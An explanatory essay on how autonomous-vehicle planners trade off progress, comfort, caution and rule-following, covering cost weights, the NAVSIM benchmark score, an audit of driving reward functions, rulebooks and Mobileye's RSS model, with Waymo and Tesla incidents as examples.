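# Who sets the safety trade-offs in autonomous driving: engineers, drivers, public raters or the law

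## What a driving system has to trade off, and where its priorities come from

An autonomous vehicle is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates, either with nobody at the wheel or with a person who only supervises. The software has to keep choosing where the car goes next, usually from several options. Approaching a junction slowly is gentler on the passengers but more annoying for the driver behind. Giving a cyclist plenty of room may put two wheels over the centre line. Anyone who builds such a system builds in some view of how much of one good to give up for another, even if nobody writes that view down. Engineers, drivers, the public and lawmakers each have some claim to supply it, and they do not always agree.

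Two filmed incidents illustrate these choices. On Guadalupe Street in Austin, Texas, an electric scooter rider hit rough ground in the bike lane and, according to MotorBiscuit, stumbled into the road in front of a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The taxi swerved into the lane on its left and missed the rider. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces a set of tests for driving software, adds that the swerve nearly took the car into oncoming traffic. The paper's other example is a Tesla that drove onto the wrong side of a two-way road to get around a large puddle.

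Chang and colleagues read the Waymo case as collision avoidance taking priority over lane keeping, and the Tesla case as passenger comfort taking priority over staying on the correct side of the road. The Waymo reading is hard to dispute. The Tesla reading is less secure because deep water can also make a car lose control, in which case going around it is partly a safety measure, and the manoeuvre alone doesn't show which priority explains it. Another Waymo car, in San Francisco, drove in the opposing lane past oncoming vehicles to get around a group of unicyclists. Waymo said, according to GovTech, that someone in the crowd might have fallen and that the car stayed in the opposing lane from "an abundance of caution".

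### Trajectories, costs and weights

Engineers have a small vocabulary for all this. A trajectory is a path with a speed at each point, which the car could follow over the next few seconds. "Stay in lane and slow to walking pace" is one trajectory, and "move left, pass the puddle, move back" is another. The planner is the part of the driving system that chooses one trajectory among the possible ones. Many planners choose with the help of a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, lower being better. In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum:

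cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × danger + w₄ × rule-breaking

Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much one consideration counts relative to the others. Only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change which trajectory the planner picks. Researchers who train software by trial and error usually speak of a reward function, where higher is better, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that this is the same function with the sign reversed. Weighted sums are common in testing too. Chang and colleagues list three planner benchmarks, nuPlan, NAVSIM and CommonRoad, that use them to combine several objectives into one score.

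The considerations fit roughly into four groups. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving objectives from earlier work and gave each a formula. The measures in the table are theirs.

| Consideration | What it covers | Ways to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | Reaching the destination without needless delay | How close the car gets to its target area |
| Comfort | A smooth ride | Total acceleration, forwards and sideways, and total jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) |
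| Caution | Avoiding crashes and keeping a margin against them | Energy exchanged in a collision; shortfall from a minimum gap or a minimum time to collision |
| Rule-following | Obeying traffic law and road markings | Speed above the limit, squared; how much of the car is on the wrong side, added up over time |

Developers make value judgments when they define these measures, before anyone picks a weight. The speeding measure squares the excess, so driving 10 km/h over the limit counts four times as much as driving 5 km/h over. A developer who thought it should count only twice as much would leave out the square. Measuring the gap to other vehicles involves a similar choice. Chang and colleagues score a trajectory by its worst shortfall, but they also tried adding up all the shortfalls, which penalizes a car more for repeatedly getting slightly too close.

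### The puddle as a sum

The Tesla's puddle example can be simplified to a choice between two trajectories. The numbers below are invented, and one unit of cost equals one second of delay.

If the car stays in its lane, it has to crawl through the water, which adds a penalty of 6 for delay and 3 for discomfort from the jolting. If it crosses the line, the delay penalty is only 0.5, but the car spends three seconds on the wrong side of the road, and each second adds a penalty of w.

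- Stay in lane: 6 + 3 = 9
- Cross the line: 0.5 + 3w

The planner crosses whenever 0.5 + 3w is less than 9, which means whenever w is below about 2.83. With w at 1, crossing costs 3.5 and the car goes around. With w at 5, crossing costs 15.5 and the car goes through the water. The cameras, the map and the forecast of other traffic are the same in both cases. A stopwatch gives the delay, but no instrument gives w, and so w is the value judgment. (Strictly, the 3 for discomfort is one as well. For a passenger who hardly minds the jolt and would put it at 1, the threshold drops to about 2.17.)

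A planner with one fixed w would drive badly, though, since it would treat a blind hilltop and a straight, empty road alike. It helps to take w apart:

w = (chance per second of a head-on crash × cost of that crash) + price of breaking the rule

Suppose the penalty for a crash is a billion units, equivalent to about 32 years of delay, and the penalty for breaking the rule is 1 per second. On a clear road the chance of a crash might be one in a billion per second, so w is 1 + 1 = 2 and the car crosses. Just before a blind hilltop the chance might be one in a million, so w is 1,001 and the car stays where it is. The car behaves differently only because the estimated chance of a crash has changed, while the values are the same. Someone has to decide how bad a crash is, and how much it matters to break a traffic rule when nobody is coming.

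The Tesla's software contains no such sum and no explicit value for w. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy, the head of the company's AI team, described an end-to-end system in which a single neural network takes in camera images and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Elluswamy used the puddle as an example of a trade-off that is hard to write in explicit code, which is part of Tesla's argument for learning values from data.

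The network's behaviour still implies a value for w. If the other invented numbers hold, a car that crosses at this puddle acts as though w were below 2.83. Suppose the same car then meets a shallower puddle, where the penalty for staying in lane is only 5, and it stays. The penalty for crossing, 0.5 + 3w, must then be more than 5, so w must be between 1.5 and 2.83. This range is only as good as the observer's guesses about delay and discomfort. And unlike a hand-written weight, which stays the same until somebody changes it, the w implied by a network's behaviour can vary from place to place. The network might drive as though w were 1 in one city and 4 in another, even when the views are equally clear, and its developers would learn of this only by comparing cases.

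Elluswamy has called such choices "mini-trolley problems", in a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The trolley problem is the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person and spares five. The label fits loosely at best, since a choice about a puddle need not involve a death, and the original puzzle may be a poor guide to everyday driving choices. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argued that a fixation on that dilemma has kept experts from seeing other design choices in autonomous cars that matter far more morally. The weights a system gives to delay and risk are a good candidate, because a car trades one against the other on every trip and may never have to choose between victims.

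### Competence and priorities

A lot of bad driving comes from a lack of competence, not from the wrong priorities. A driving system has to tell water from dark tarmac, predict whether a car will come over the hill and hold its line on a wet road. Everyone affected wants it to do these things well, and no set of priorities makes up for doing them badly. As a rough test, a disagreement about what the car should do is about priorities if the people concerned would still disagree after learning all the facts.

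By that test, the scooter case is mostly about competence. Hardly anybody thinks the Waymo should have kept its lane and hit the rider, and the achievement was detecting the fall and reacting in time. Elluswamy's talk has an example of each kind. In the first, a Tesla on a highway began braking hard, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, as another car spun towards a barrier and before that car bounced back into the Tesla's lane. Nobody would want it to brake later. In the second, a car approaching an ordinary obstacle can brake early for a smooth ride or hold its speed and brake late, and people differ on which they prefer.

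Waymo's recall reports show how hard it can be to separate a driving system's technical faults from its priorities. Manufacturers file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, when they find a safety defect, which for Waymo is usually in the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). The car had detected the water, so the defect was in its response. But it had detected only that the water might be impassable. Better cameras can reduce that uncertainty but not remove it, so how sure a system should be that a road is passable before it drives on remains a question of priorities.

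In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described cars that entered closed freeway lanes in construction zones, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May 2026. The company said its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. These faults look the same from outside, since the car enters the closed lane either way. The new software improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards.

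The school bus recall of December 2025 is the most instructive, because a change in the cars' competence exposed a priority that had gone unnoticed. Waymo's cars had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing then set off again because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The rule against blocking priority vehicles had not changed, but the new predictions brought it into conflict with the duty to stay stopped, and it took precedence. The remedy gave precedence to staying stopped.

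### Who could supply the number, and who lives with it

Developers can choose w themselves, adjusting it until the car's driving in simulation looks right to them, or they can rank the rules in order of importance instead of using numbers. They can also estimate w from recordings of people driving. If most drivers with a clear view go around a puddle like this one, that is evidence of a low w. Another option is to show people both trajectories and ask which is better. Chang and colleagues checked their own ranking of rules against judgments of this kind, and the two agreed about 81% of the time. The law can also settle the matter by forbidding the manoeuvre, allowing it under certain conditions, or holding a company responsible after a crash for failing to take reasonable care.

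Recordings show how people drive under pressures such as being late for work, while raters say what driving they approve of when they aren't under those pressures. There is no reason to expect the same w from both, and a traffic code may prohibit behavior that drivers and raters accept.

A company can also choose caution over progress by not driving, which is a blunt trade-off because people who want a ride cannot get one. After the April flood, Waymo told NHTSA that its interim remedy was to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. When a storm flooded parts of the Bay Area in November 2026, Waymo suspended its service there, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

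The choice of weight affects people other than whoever makes it. In the puddle example, the passengers get a quicker and smoother ride, while a driver coming the other way bears part of the risk and gets no benefit. If the car stops at the water instead, it delays the people behind it. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* describes other vehicles working their way around a Waymo that had stopped at water on North Lamar. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that another Waymo stopped in San Francisco during the November storm and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. It is hard to tell from the street whether that car stopped out of caution or confusion, but the drivers stuck behind it were delayed either way.

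The full list of affected people is long. Knox and colleagues count passengers, taxi and ride-hailing companies, car makers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles, nearby residents and society at large. For present purposes they fall into four groups:

- passengers, who feel the delay and the jolts and share the crash risk;
- other road users and residents, who never agreed to the trade-off;
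- operators and manufacturers, who pay for crashes, recalls and lost fares;
- regulators, who answer to the public for what they allow on the road.

Knox and colleagues note that the weight each group's interests deserve may vary between manufacturers and between regions with different driving cultures, so there may be no single right cost function. They looked for research on how to measure whether a given function fits the interests of the people it affects, and found none. As far as they could tell from anecdotes, developers trained a system on a candidate function, watched it drive, and judged by eye.

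## The case for engineers setting the weights

The most direct arrangement is for the people who write the planner to choose its weights too. This produces an engineered cost, a cost function whose terms and weights are chosen by developers instead of learned from people's behaviour or judgments. The case for it rests mostly on accountability, so its defenders don't have to believe that engineers have better values than anyone else. Anyone with access to the code can read the weights and work out, before the car is driven, how it will trade delay against danger. If that trade-off looks wrong, a developer can change one number and rerun the same tests. If a regulator or a court later asks why the car crossed the centre line, it can examine the weights and identify the company that chose them.

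A developer who wrote the puddle's w into the code can look it up instead of inferring it from the car's behaviour. How useful this is depends on whether engineers actually check their numbers. Research software is a good place to find out, since researchers often publish their weights.

### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM is a public benchmark for driving software, built from recordings of real driving. The software receives the sensor data from one moment in a recorded scene and returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then works out what would have happened if the car had followed it while everyone else moved as they did in the recording. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores the result between 0 and 1, higher being better:

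score = no-collision × on-road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

The part in brackets is a weighted sum like the one for the puddle, but with the sign reversed, and dividing by 12 keeps it from exceeding 1. The two terms in front multiply that sum. If the car is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, the no-collision term is 0, which makes the whole score 0. The score is also 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. Hitting a traffic cone or another static object only halves the score.

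The multipliers are there because a plain weighted sum puts a price on everything, so enough progress can always pay for a crash. After a multiplication by zero, no amount of progress helps. (Ranking the rules in order of priority is another way to get this effect.)

*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) defines the other terms. Progress is the distance the car covers along its route, as a share of the distance it could have covered safely. That safe distance is estimated by a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene. Time-to-collision and comfort are both pass or fail. The car fails on time-to-collision if, at any moment, keeping its speed and heading would lead to a collision within 0.9 seconds. It fails on comfort if its acceleration or jerk exceeds limits based on human driving.

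With these definitions anybody can work out what the score rewards:

| What the car does in the four seconds | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers 80% of the safe distance, smoothly and with good margins | (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 | 0.92 |
| Covers all of it smoothly, but fails the 0.9-second test | (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 12 | 0.58 |
| Stays parked | (0 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 | 0.58 |
| Covers all of it and hits a cyclist | 0 × the rest | 0 |

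A near miss at full speed therefore counts the same as not moving. Many people would dispute that, and they can because the numbers are public.

Scoring any crash as zero rules out trading a certain crash for progress, but the other weights still determine, as a side effect, how much risk of a crash the score tolerates. This matters because a planner usually chooses between trajectories that each carry some chance of a crash. Suppose one planner stays parked in every scene and averages 0.58. Another drives perfectly in 60% of scenes and hits somebody in the other 40%, so it averages 0.60 and ranks higher. The two would tie if the second crashed in five scenes out of twelve. Serious entries crash far less often than that, and nobody decides whether to put a car on the road by this score alone.

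The same trade appears on a much smaller scale near the top of the rankings. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a learned planner that scores 94.6 out of 100, against 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The planner makes more progress than the humans (91.6 against 87.5), but this is just outweighed by slightly lower scores for avoiding collisions (99.1 against 100), staying on the road (99.2 against 100) and time-to-collision (96.9 against 100). The humans' perfect scores are partly an artefact of how the benchmark's makers filtered the scenes. They removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, mostly to get rid of labelling errors, but this also removed any scene with an at-fault human collision.

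NAVSIM's developers took the weights of 5, 5 and 2 from an earlier planner and from a 2023 competition based on nuPlan, a dataset from the robotaxi developer Motional. When they tested equal weights instead, the top three entries in NAVSIM's own 2024 competition, which drew 143 teams, kept their places. This is a useful check on a ranking of finished planners, but it doesn't show how a planner trained on different weights would have driven.

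The difference matters because developers now also train on the score. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses it both to build the training reward and to evaluate the result. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights 5, 5 and 2 inside a reward that adds up logarithms of the subscores. A subscore of 1, the maximum, adds nothing because its logarithm is 0, while a subscore close to zero subtracts an enormous amount, so progress can't make up for a collision. The developers choose the other weights in the reward by hand. Driving networks in 2026 are therefore learning from weights picked for a 2023 competition, and the robustness of the top three places is a weak justification for that.

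### Correcting a score in public

The later history of NAVSIM supports letting engineers set the weights. Its first version ignored traffic lights because the labels were unreliable, and Dauner and colleagues kept finding human drivers penalized for red lights they hadn't run. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, which added traffic lights and driving direction as multipliers. The weighted part of the score now has five terms. Progress and time-to-collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2.

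The second version also waives the penalty for a breach if the human driver in the recording committed the same one in the same scene. Cao and colleagues give the example of briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. A planner that crosses into that lane to avoid the puddle would therefore lose no points for doing so if the recorded driver had done the same. The engineers have let the recorded driver make part of the decision, and anyone can read the line of the formula that allows this. The maintainers later had to fix the software behind this exemption, and *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the fix with an asterisk to distinguish them. Both versions remain in use, and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) describes both.

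The revision probably had one unintended effect. A parked car passes the tests for lane keeping and comfort, so it can now earn 11 of 16 points in a single scene, up from 7 of 12, which raises its score from 0.58 to 0.69. Progress still has a weight of 5, but it counts for less because the total weight has risen from 12 to 16. Effects like this can take some arithmetic to notice, even when the weights are easy to read.

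### An audit of 19 reward functions

Knox and colleagues did that sort of arithmetic on other people's work. They collected 19 papers, published between 2017 and 2020, in which software learned to drive by reinforcement learning, where it tries things, mostly in simulation, and receives reward for what goes well. The audit covered research code, not the planners in commercial robotaxis, and it is now dated, but it remains a careful look at how engineers set weights by hand.

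In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward depended on driving habits as well as outcomes. Researchers call this reward shaping, and they do it because a learner that gets feedback only on arriving or crashing may take an extremely long time to improve. The shaped rewards favoured staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are decent rules of thumb, but they are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. One team, whose software drove in a racing game, noticed that its car stuck to the centre of the track when a better line was available, because the reward favoured the centre.

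A trade-off between real outcomes doesn't have this problem. A correctly weighted fuel-cost term may make the car accelerate a little less, but the crash term will outweigh it when hard acceleration would prevent a collision. Some forms of shaping are also harmless, because they provably leave the best way of driving unchanged. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely. Eight used shaping, and none of those discussed such a guarantee.

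In a cruder check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher value. This is easy to do by accident. If a reward function gives 100 points for progress over a whole trip and subtracts 30 for a crash, then crashing at the halfway mark scores 50 − 30 = 20, and staying parked scores 0.

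The eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their weights had all used trial and error. They adjusted the weights and retrained until the software drove well enough. Weights chosen this way may end up fitted to a particular learning algorithm and to the short training runs that developers use while tuning. The same weights may produce different driving with longer training or on different streets.

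Tuning the weights by hand may remove loopholes, a well-known failure of learned behaviour in which a car might, for example, drive in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers and suspected that tuning had removed them. They also accept changing a reward when watching the car changes the designer's view of good driving. A defender of hand-set weights would say that engineers are doing exactly this, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer who raised a weight had learned something about driving or just wanted the training run to work.

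The audit is awkward for both sides of the argument. Engineers had set these weights badly, but outsiders could show this with a few lines of algebra because the weights were explicit. But only one of the ten closely studied papers had fully described its learning problem in print, and Knox and colleagues had to request details about the other nine by correspondence.

Knox and colleagues also tried writing some of the terms themselves and found it difficult. The natural measure of progress is the share of the route completed. By that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway is as good as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. They suggested expressing every outcome in money to avoid arbitrary units, but did not work out a function that does this.

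### Indifference points

A reward function that ranks parking above a certain crash can still be far too tolerant of risk. To measure the tolerance, Knox and colleagues used an indifference point, the crash rate at which a cost or reward function treats driving and staying parked as equally good. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the point is where

p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing = value of parking

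An invented reward function for a 1 km trip gives 100 points for progress over the whole distance and subtracts 150 for a crash. Arriving is then worth 100, crashing halfway is worth 50 − 150 = −100, and parking is worth 0. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and parking are worth the same when 100p − 100(1 − p) = 0, so p is one half. At that rate there is one crash for every completed trip. The completed trip covers 1 km and the crashed one covers half a kilometre, so under this reward function, driving scores the same as parking even with a crash every 1.5 km.

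The general version is simple. If a crash costs C, the number of completed trips per crash at the indifference point is (C − 50) ÷ 100. Adding the half kilometre from the crashed trip gives

kilometres per crash = C ÷ 100

A car that receives a reward of 100 per kilometre breaks even when the reward it collects between crashes equals the penalty for one crash. A developer who wants driving to be worthwhile only at one crash per million kilometres or better therefore needs a penalty of about 100 million. A penalty of 150 is too small by a factor of more than 600,000, though it might look severe next to a reward of 100.

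Knox and colleagues converted the published reward functions in this way and compared them with American drivers. The comparison included drivers aged 16 and 17, who have the most crashes per kilometre, and an estimate for drivers of that age who are legally drunk. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'. Under the most cautious one, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would still have been acceptable.

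The comparison is rough. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police, the figure for drunk teenagers is the sober rate multiplied by 37, and one of the nine reward functions was for the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But the gap is a factor of 2,000, so the conclusion can hold despite a good deal of error.

A more serious reservation is that the indifference point gives only the worst driving that a reward function scores above parking, and a car trained on that function may drive much better. With the penalty at 150, arriving is still worth 200 more than crashing at the halfway mark, so a skilled planner has a strong incentive to arrive. The low penalty does harm when caution reduces the reward. Suppose the reward also takes off 1 for every second of delay, and slowing down for a parked van takes two seconds and removes a 1% chance of a crash. Slowing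 down then gains 1% of 200, which is 2, and loses 2 for the delay, so the car doesn't slow down for any risk below 1%.

### Why developers keep the penalty small

Low crash penalties have a practical purpose, which is to keep a new learner driving long enough to improve. At the start of training it drives so badly that, with a penalty of 100 million per crash, its best option is to stop moving altogether, and then it never learns to drive better.

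Knox and colleagues suggested that developers either give the learner a reasonable driving policy before training begins, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In either case, the designer specifies the true penalty independently of how well the learner currently drives. Both approaches are sensible, but they left it to future work to show that such training succeeds in practice.

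The problem was still around in 2025. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on a deliberately simple reward. Completing a route earns 100 points. Lesser faults such as speeding multiply the reward for progress by a factor below 1. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. Jaeger and colleagues explain that this final penalty has to be small enough not to punish the learner for starting to drive. Their reward fails the test from the audit, since a crash halfway is worth about 49 points and parking is worth 0. But the car still learns to avoid crashing, mainly because a crash halfway also forfeits the other 50 points on the route.

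Experiments by Jaeger and colleagues also show that a car can learn to stay still for reasons other than a heavy crash penalty. They compared their simple reward with a popular older one that added up separate terms for the right speed, position and direction. The right speed at a red light is zero, so under the older reward a waiting car collected reward steadily at no risk, and some of the learners sat through the green light to wait for the next red one. When the software learned from larger batches of experience at a time, the older reward left the car parked on many routes, and its driving score was 2, against 38 with the simple reward. With small batches the older reward did better, scoring 34 against 21. The simple reward reached 64 after much longer training. These results favour engineers who use few terms and reward outcomes, as Knox and colleagues had recommended, but they don't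 show how large a crash penalty should be.

A planner that only compares trajectories by a hand-written cost function does not learn from experience, so its developers can set the crash penalty at 100 million. But a one-in-a-million chance of a crash then adds an expected penalty of 100, as much as the whole 1 km trip is worth. The software's estimates of such small probabilities may well be off by that much, in which case the errors determine whether the car moves. A crash penalty that matches society's tolerance for risk is therefore usable only with very good predictions.

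### How developers set rewards now

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many older practices still in use. The most basic safety term was a fixed, hand-picked penalty, the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine of the papers they reviewed left out comfort. They also found that existing industry standards, such as ISO 26262 on the safety of vehicle electronics, don't define safety in a form a reward function could use.

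Some newer work trains driving software on many sets of weights instead of one. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train software by letting simulated cars drive among copies of themselves. Each car receives its own randomly drawn weights, which the network takes as input, so a single network learns to drive cautiously, aggressively or anywhere in between. The developers pick a setting after training. This strengthens the engineers' case in one respect, because they can change a weight without retraining the network.

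Rowe and colleagues publish every weight, including those for a setting they label "careful-driver". In that setting, the penalty for a crash is 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is 3 for leaving the road and 1 for running a red light, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. At 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, the crash penalty is 4. Counting only crashes and arrivals, driving then scores the same as staying put if the car completes four trips per crash. No trip lasts longer than 20 seconds, so even a setting meant to be careful breaks even at less than a kilometre of driving per crash. The network still got the best overall driving score when Rowe and colleagues compared it with other planners in a realistic simulator, so a network can drive competently even if its weights imply a poor break-even point.

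Another oddity in the printed list is that the careful setting gives speeding a weight of zero. This matters little because the simulator caps each car's speed, but it sets the cap at the highest speed the human driver reached in the recording, plus a margin, regardless of the posted limit. A reader can find all this in a table and object to it.

Sisask and colleagues (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use the same approach, drawing the collision weight between 0 and 1 to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver. They followed the published description of an earlier system, Gigaflow, and found that it contradicted itself about the reward at stop lines, so weights can be published and still be unclear. Engineers also still have to use judgment when the weights are random. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that the design effort moves from the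 reward to the range of weights to draw from, and somebody also has to decide which setting counts as careful.

All of these are research systems, but companies are involved in some of them. Three of the researchers on the paper by Rowe and colleagues have ties to Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, although the weights they published are for a simulator, not Torc's trucks. Autoware, an open-source driving system, goes further in one respect. Its *EPDMS Metrics* explains, with equations, how its developers adapted the second NAVSIM score to evaluate their own planner. The equations show how the developers grade the driving, but the planner may use different costs on the road.

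Waymo's recall reports give some information about cars that carry passengers, but only in words. The report on closed freeway lanes shows that construction zones moved up in priority, but an outsider would need the exchange rate between priorities to work out when the planner would be indifferent between two options. When a company keeps a commercial planner's weights private, the people who can read, test and dispute them are mostly the engineers who set them.

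## The case for engineers ranking the rules

A weighted sum gives a crash a finite penalty, and some engineers object to that however large the penalty is. Suppose the penalty is a billion for a crash, as in the puddle example, and one for a slight jolt. A planner multiplies each penalty by its probability, so it would accept a one-in-two-billion chance of a crash to spare its passengers a single jolt. A higher crash penalty would only reduce the chance it accepts. Engineers could instead rank the considerations, so that comfort decides only between trajectories that do equally well on collisions. They then wouldn't have to decide how many jolts are as bad as a crash.

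The objection does not apply if the car either keeps or breaks each rule, with no degrees in between, because weights can then reproduce a ranking exactly. Chang and colleagues score driving software this way in their benchmark, where the weight of a rule is 2 raised to the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules in strict order get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. But a scrape then counts as much as a fatal impact. If the score reflects how bad or how likely a breach is, finite weights can no longer guarantee the order.

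### Rules, violation scores and priorities

The standard way of ranking rules comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebook, a set of driving rules with an order of priority, which is used to rank trajectories without giving the rules weights.

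Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. No outcome is ruled out completely, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to choose one. The scores therefore have to guide the car even while it is breaking the rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that has already gone over the limit can't improve its score by slowing down, but it can if the rule counts the seconds spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting somebody still brakes.

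The priority order may put one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave them unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-priority rule. If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the rulebook doesn't rank them.

In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches an obstacle in its lane, with four possible trajectories and four rules to check them against. A 1 means the trajectory breaks that rule.

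| Trajectory | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop behind it | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | Third |
| Cross the line and take a longer way round | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

Engineers could rank "don't get blocked" first and "keep the path short" last, with clearance and lane keeping in between, unranked against each other. Stopping would then lose to all three alternatives, because each does better on the top rule. The two trajectories that cross the line differ only in length, so the shorter one would win. But the rulebook would not rank that trajectory against squeezing past, because the two tie on the top rule, and squeezing past is worse on clearance while crossing is worse on lane keeping.

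Censi and colleagues see leaving two rules unranked as an advantage, because a specification should leave open whatever its writers don't care about. But the car still has to act, so a developer must eventually rank the two rules. The researchers' planner crossed the line when they ranked clearance first, but stayed in its lane and passed with less clearance when they ranked lane keeping first.

They also proved that developers can complete a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference already in it: by ranking an unranked pair, merging equally ranked rules into one score, or adding a new rule at the bottom. A government could therefore fix the top of the order and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. The merged score may be a weighted sum, so developers can still weigh equally ranked rules against each other, but those weights can't affect higher-ranked rules.

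In the Tesla puddle case, a rulebook that ranks "stay on the correct side" above comfort and delay makes the car drive through the water, even if the road is empty. This is the same as setting w to infinity. If the developers count deep water as a blockage and rank avoiding blockages above lane keeping, the car goes around. The choice then depends on how deep the water must be to count as a blockage, and an observer who reads only the order of the rules would miss that.

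A ranking makes decisions easier to explain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) proves that if the best trajectory does worse than an alternative on one rule, it must do better on another rule that is not lower in priority. An engineer can name that rule to a regulator. With a weighted sum, the engineer can often say only that many terms each contributed a little.

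Even Censi and colleagues, who invented the rulebook, wrote that the main safety and liability priorities "should not be up to engineers" and should come from national or global regulation after public debate. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules, down to "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups.

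### A formal definition of a safe gap

Censi and colleagues also tried ranking collisions by fault. They simulated two oncoming vehicles, one in each lane, appearing about 12 metres ahead of a test car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions ranked as equally bad, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic, which meant a harder crash but one that wasn't its fault.

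Such a ranking needs a definition of fault. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, had proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented it as a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care. It formalizes five common-sense rules:

1. Stay far enough back not to run into the car ahead.
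2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on having priority if another driver fails to give way.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that can be prevented without causing a different one.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls for proof of safety because, it argues, test driving could never supply enough evidence. It puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argues that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that through test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

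The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind may still be accelerating during its reaction time, and then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. The gap is safe if the two never touch:

gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_own) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_lead)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_own or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_lead. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

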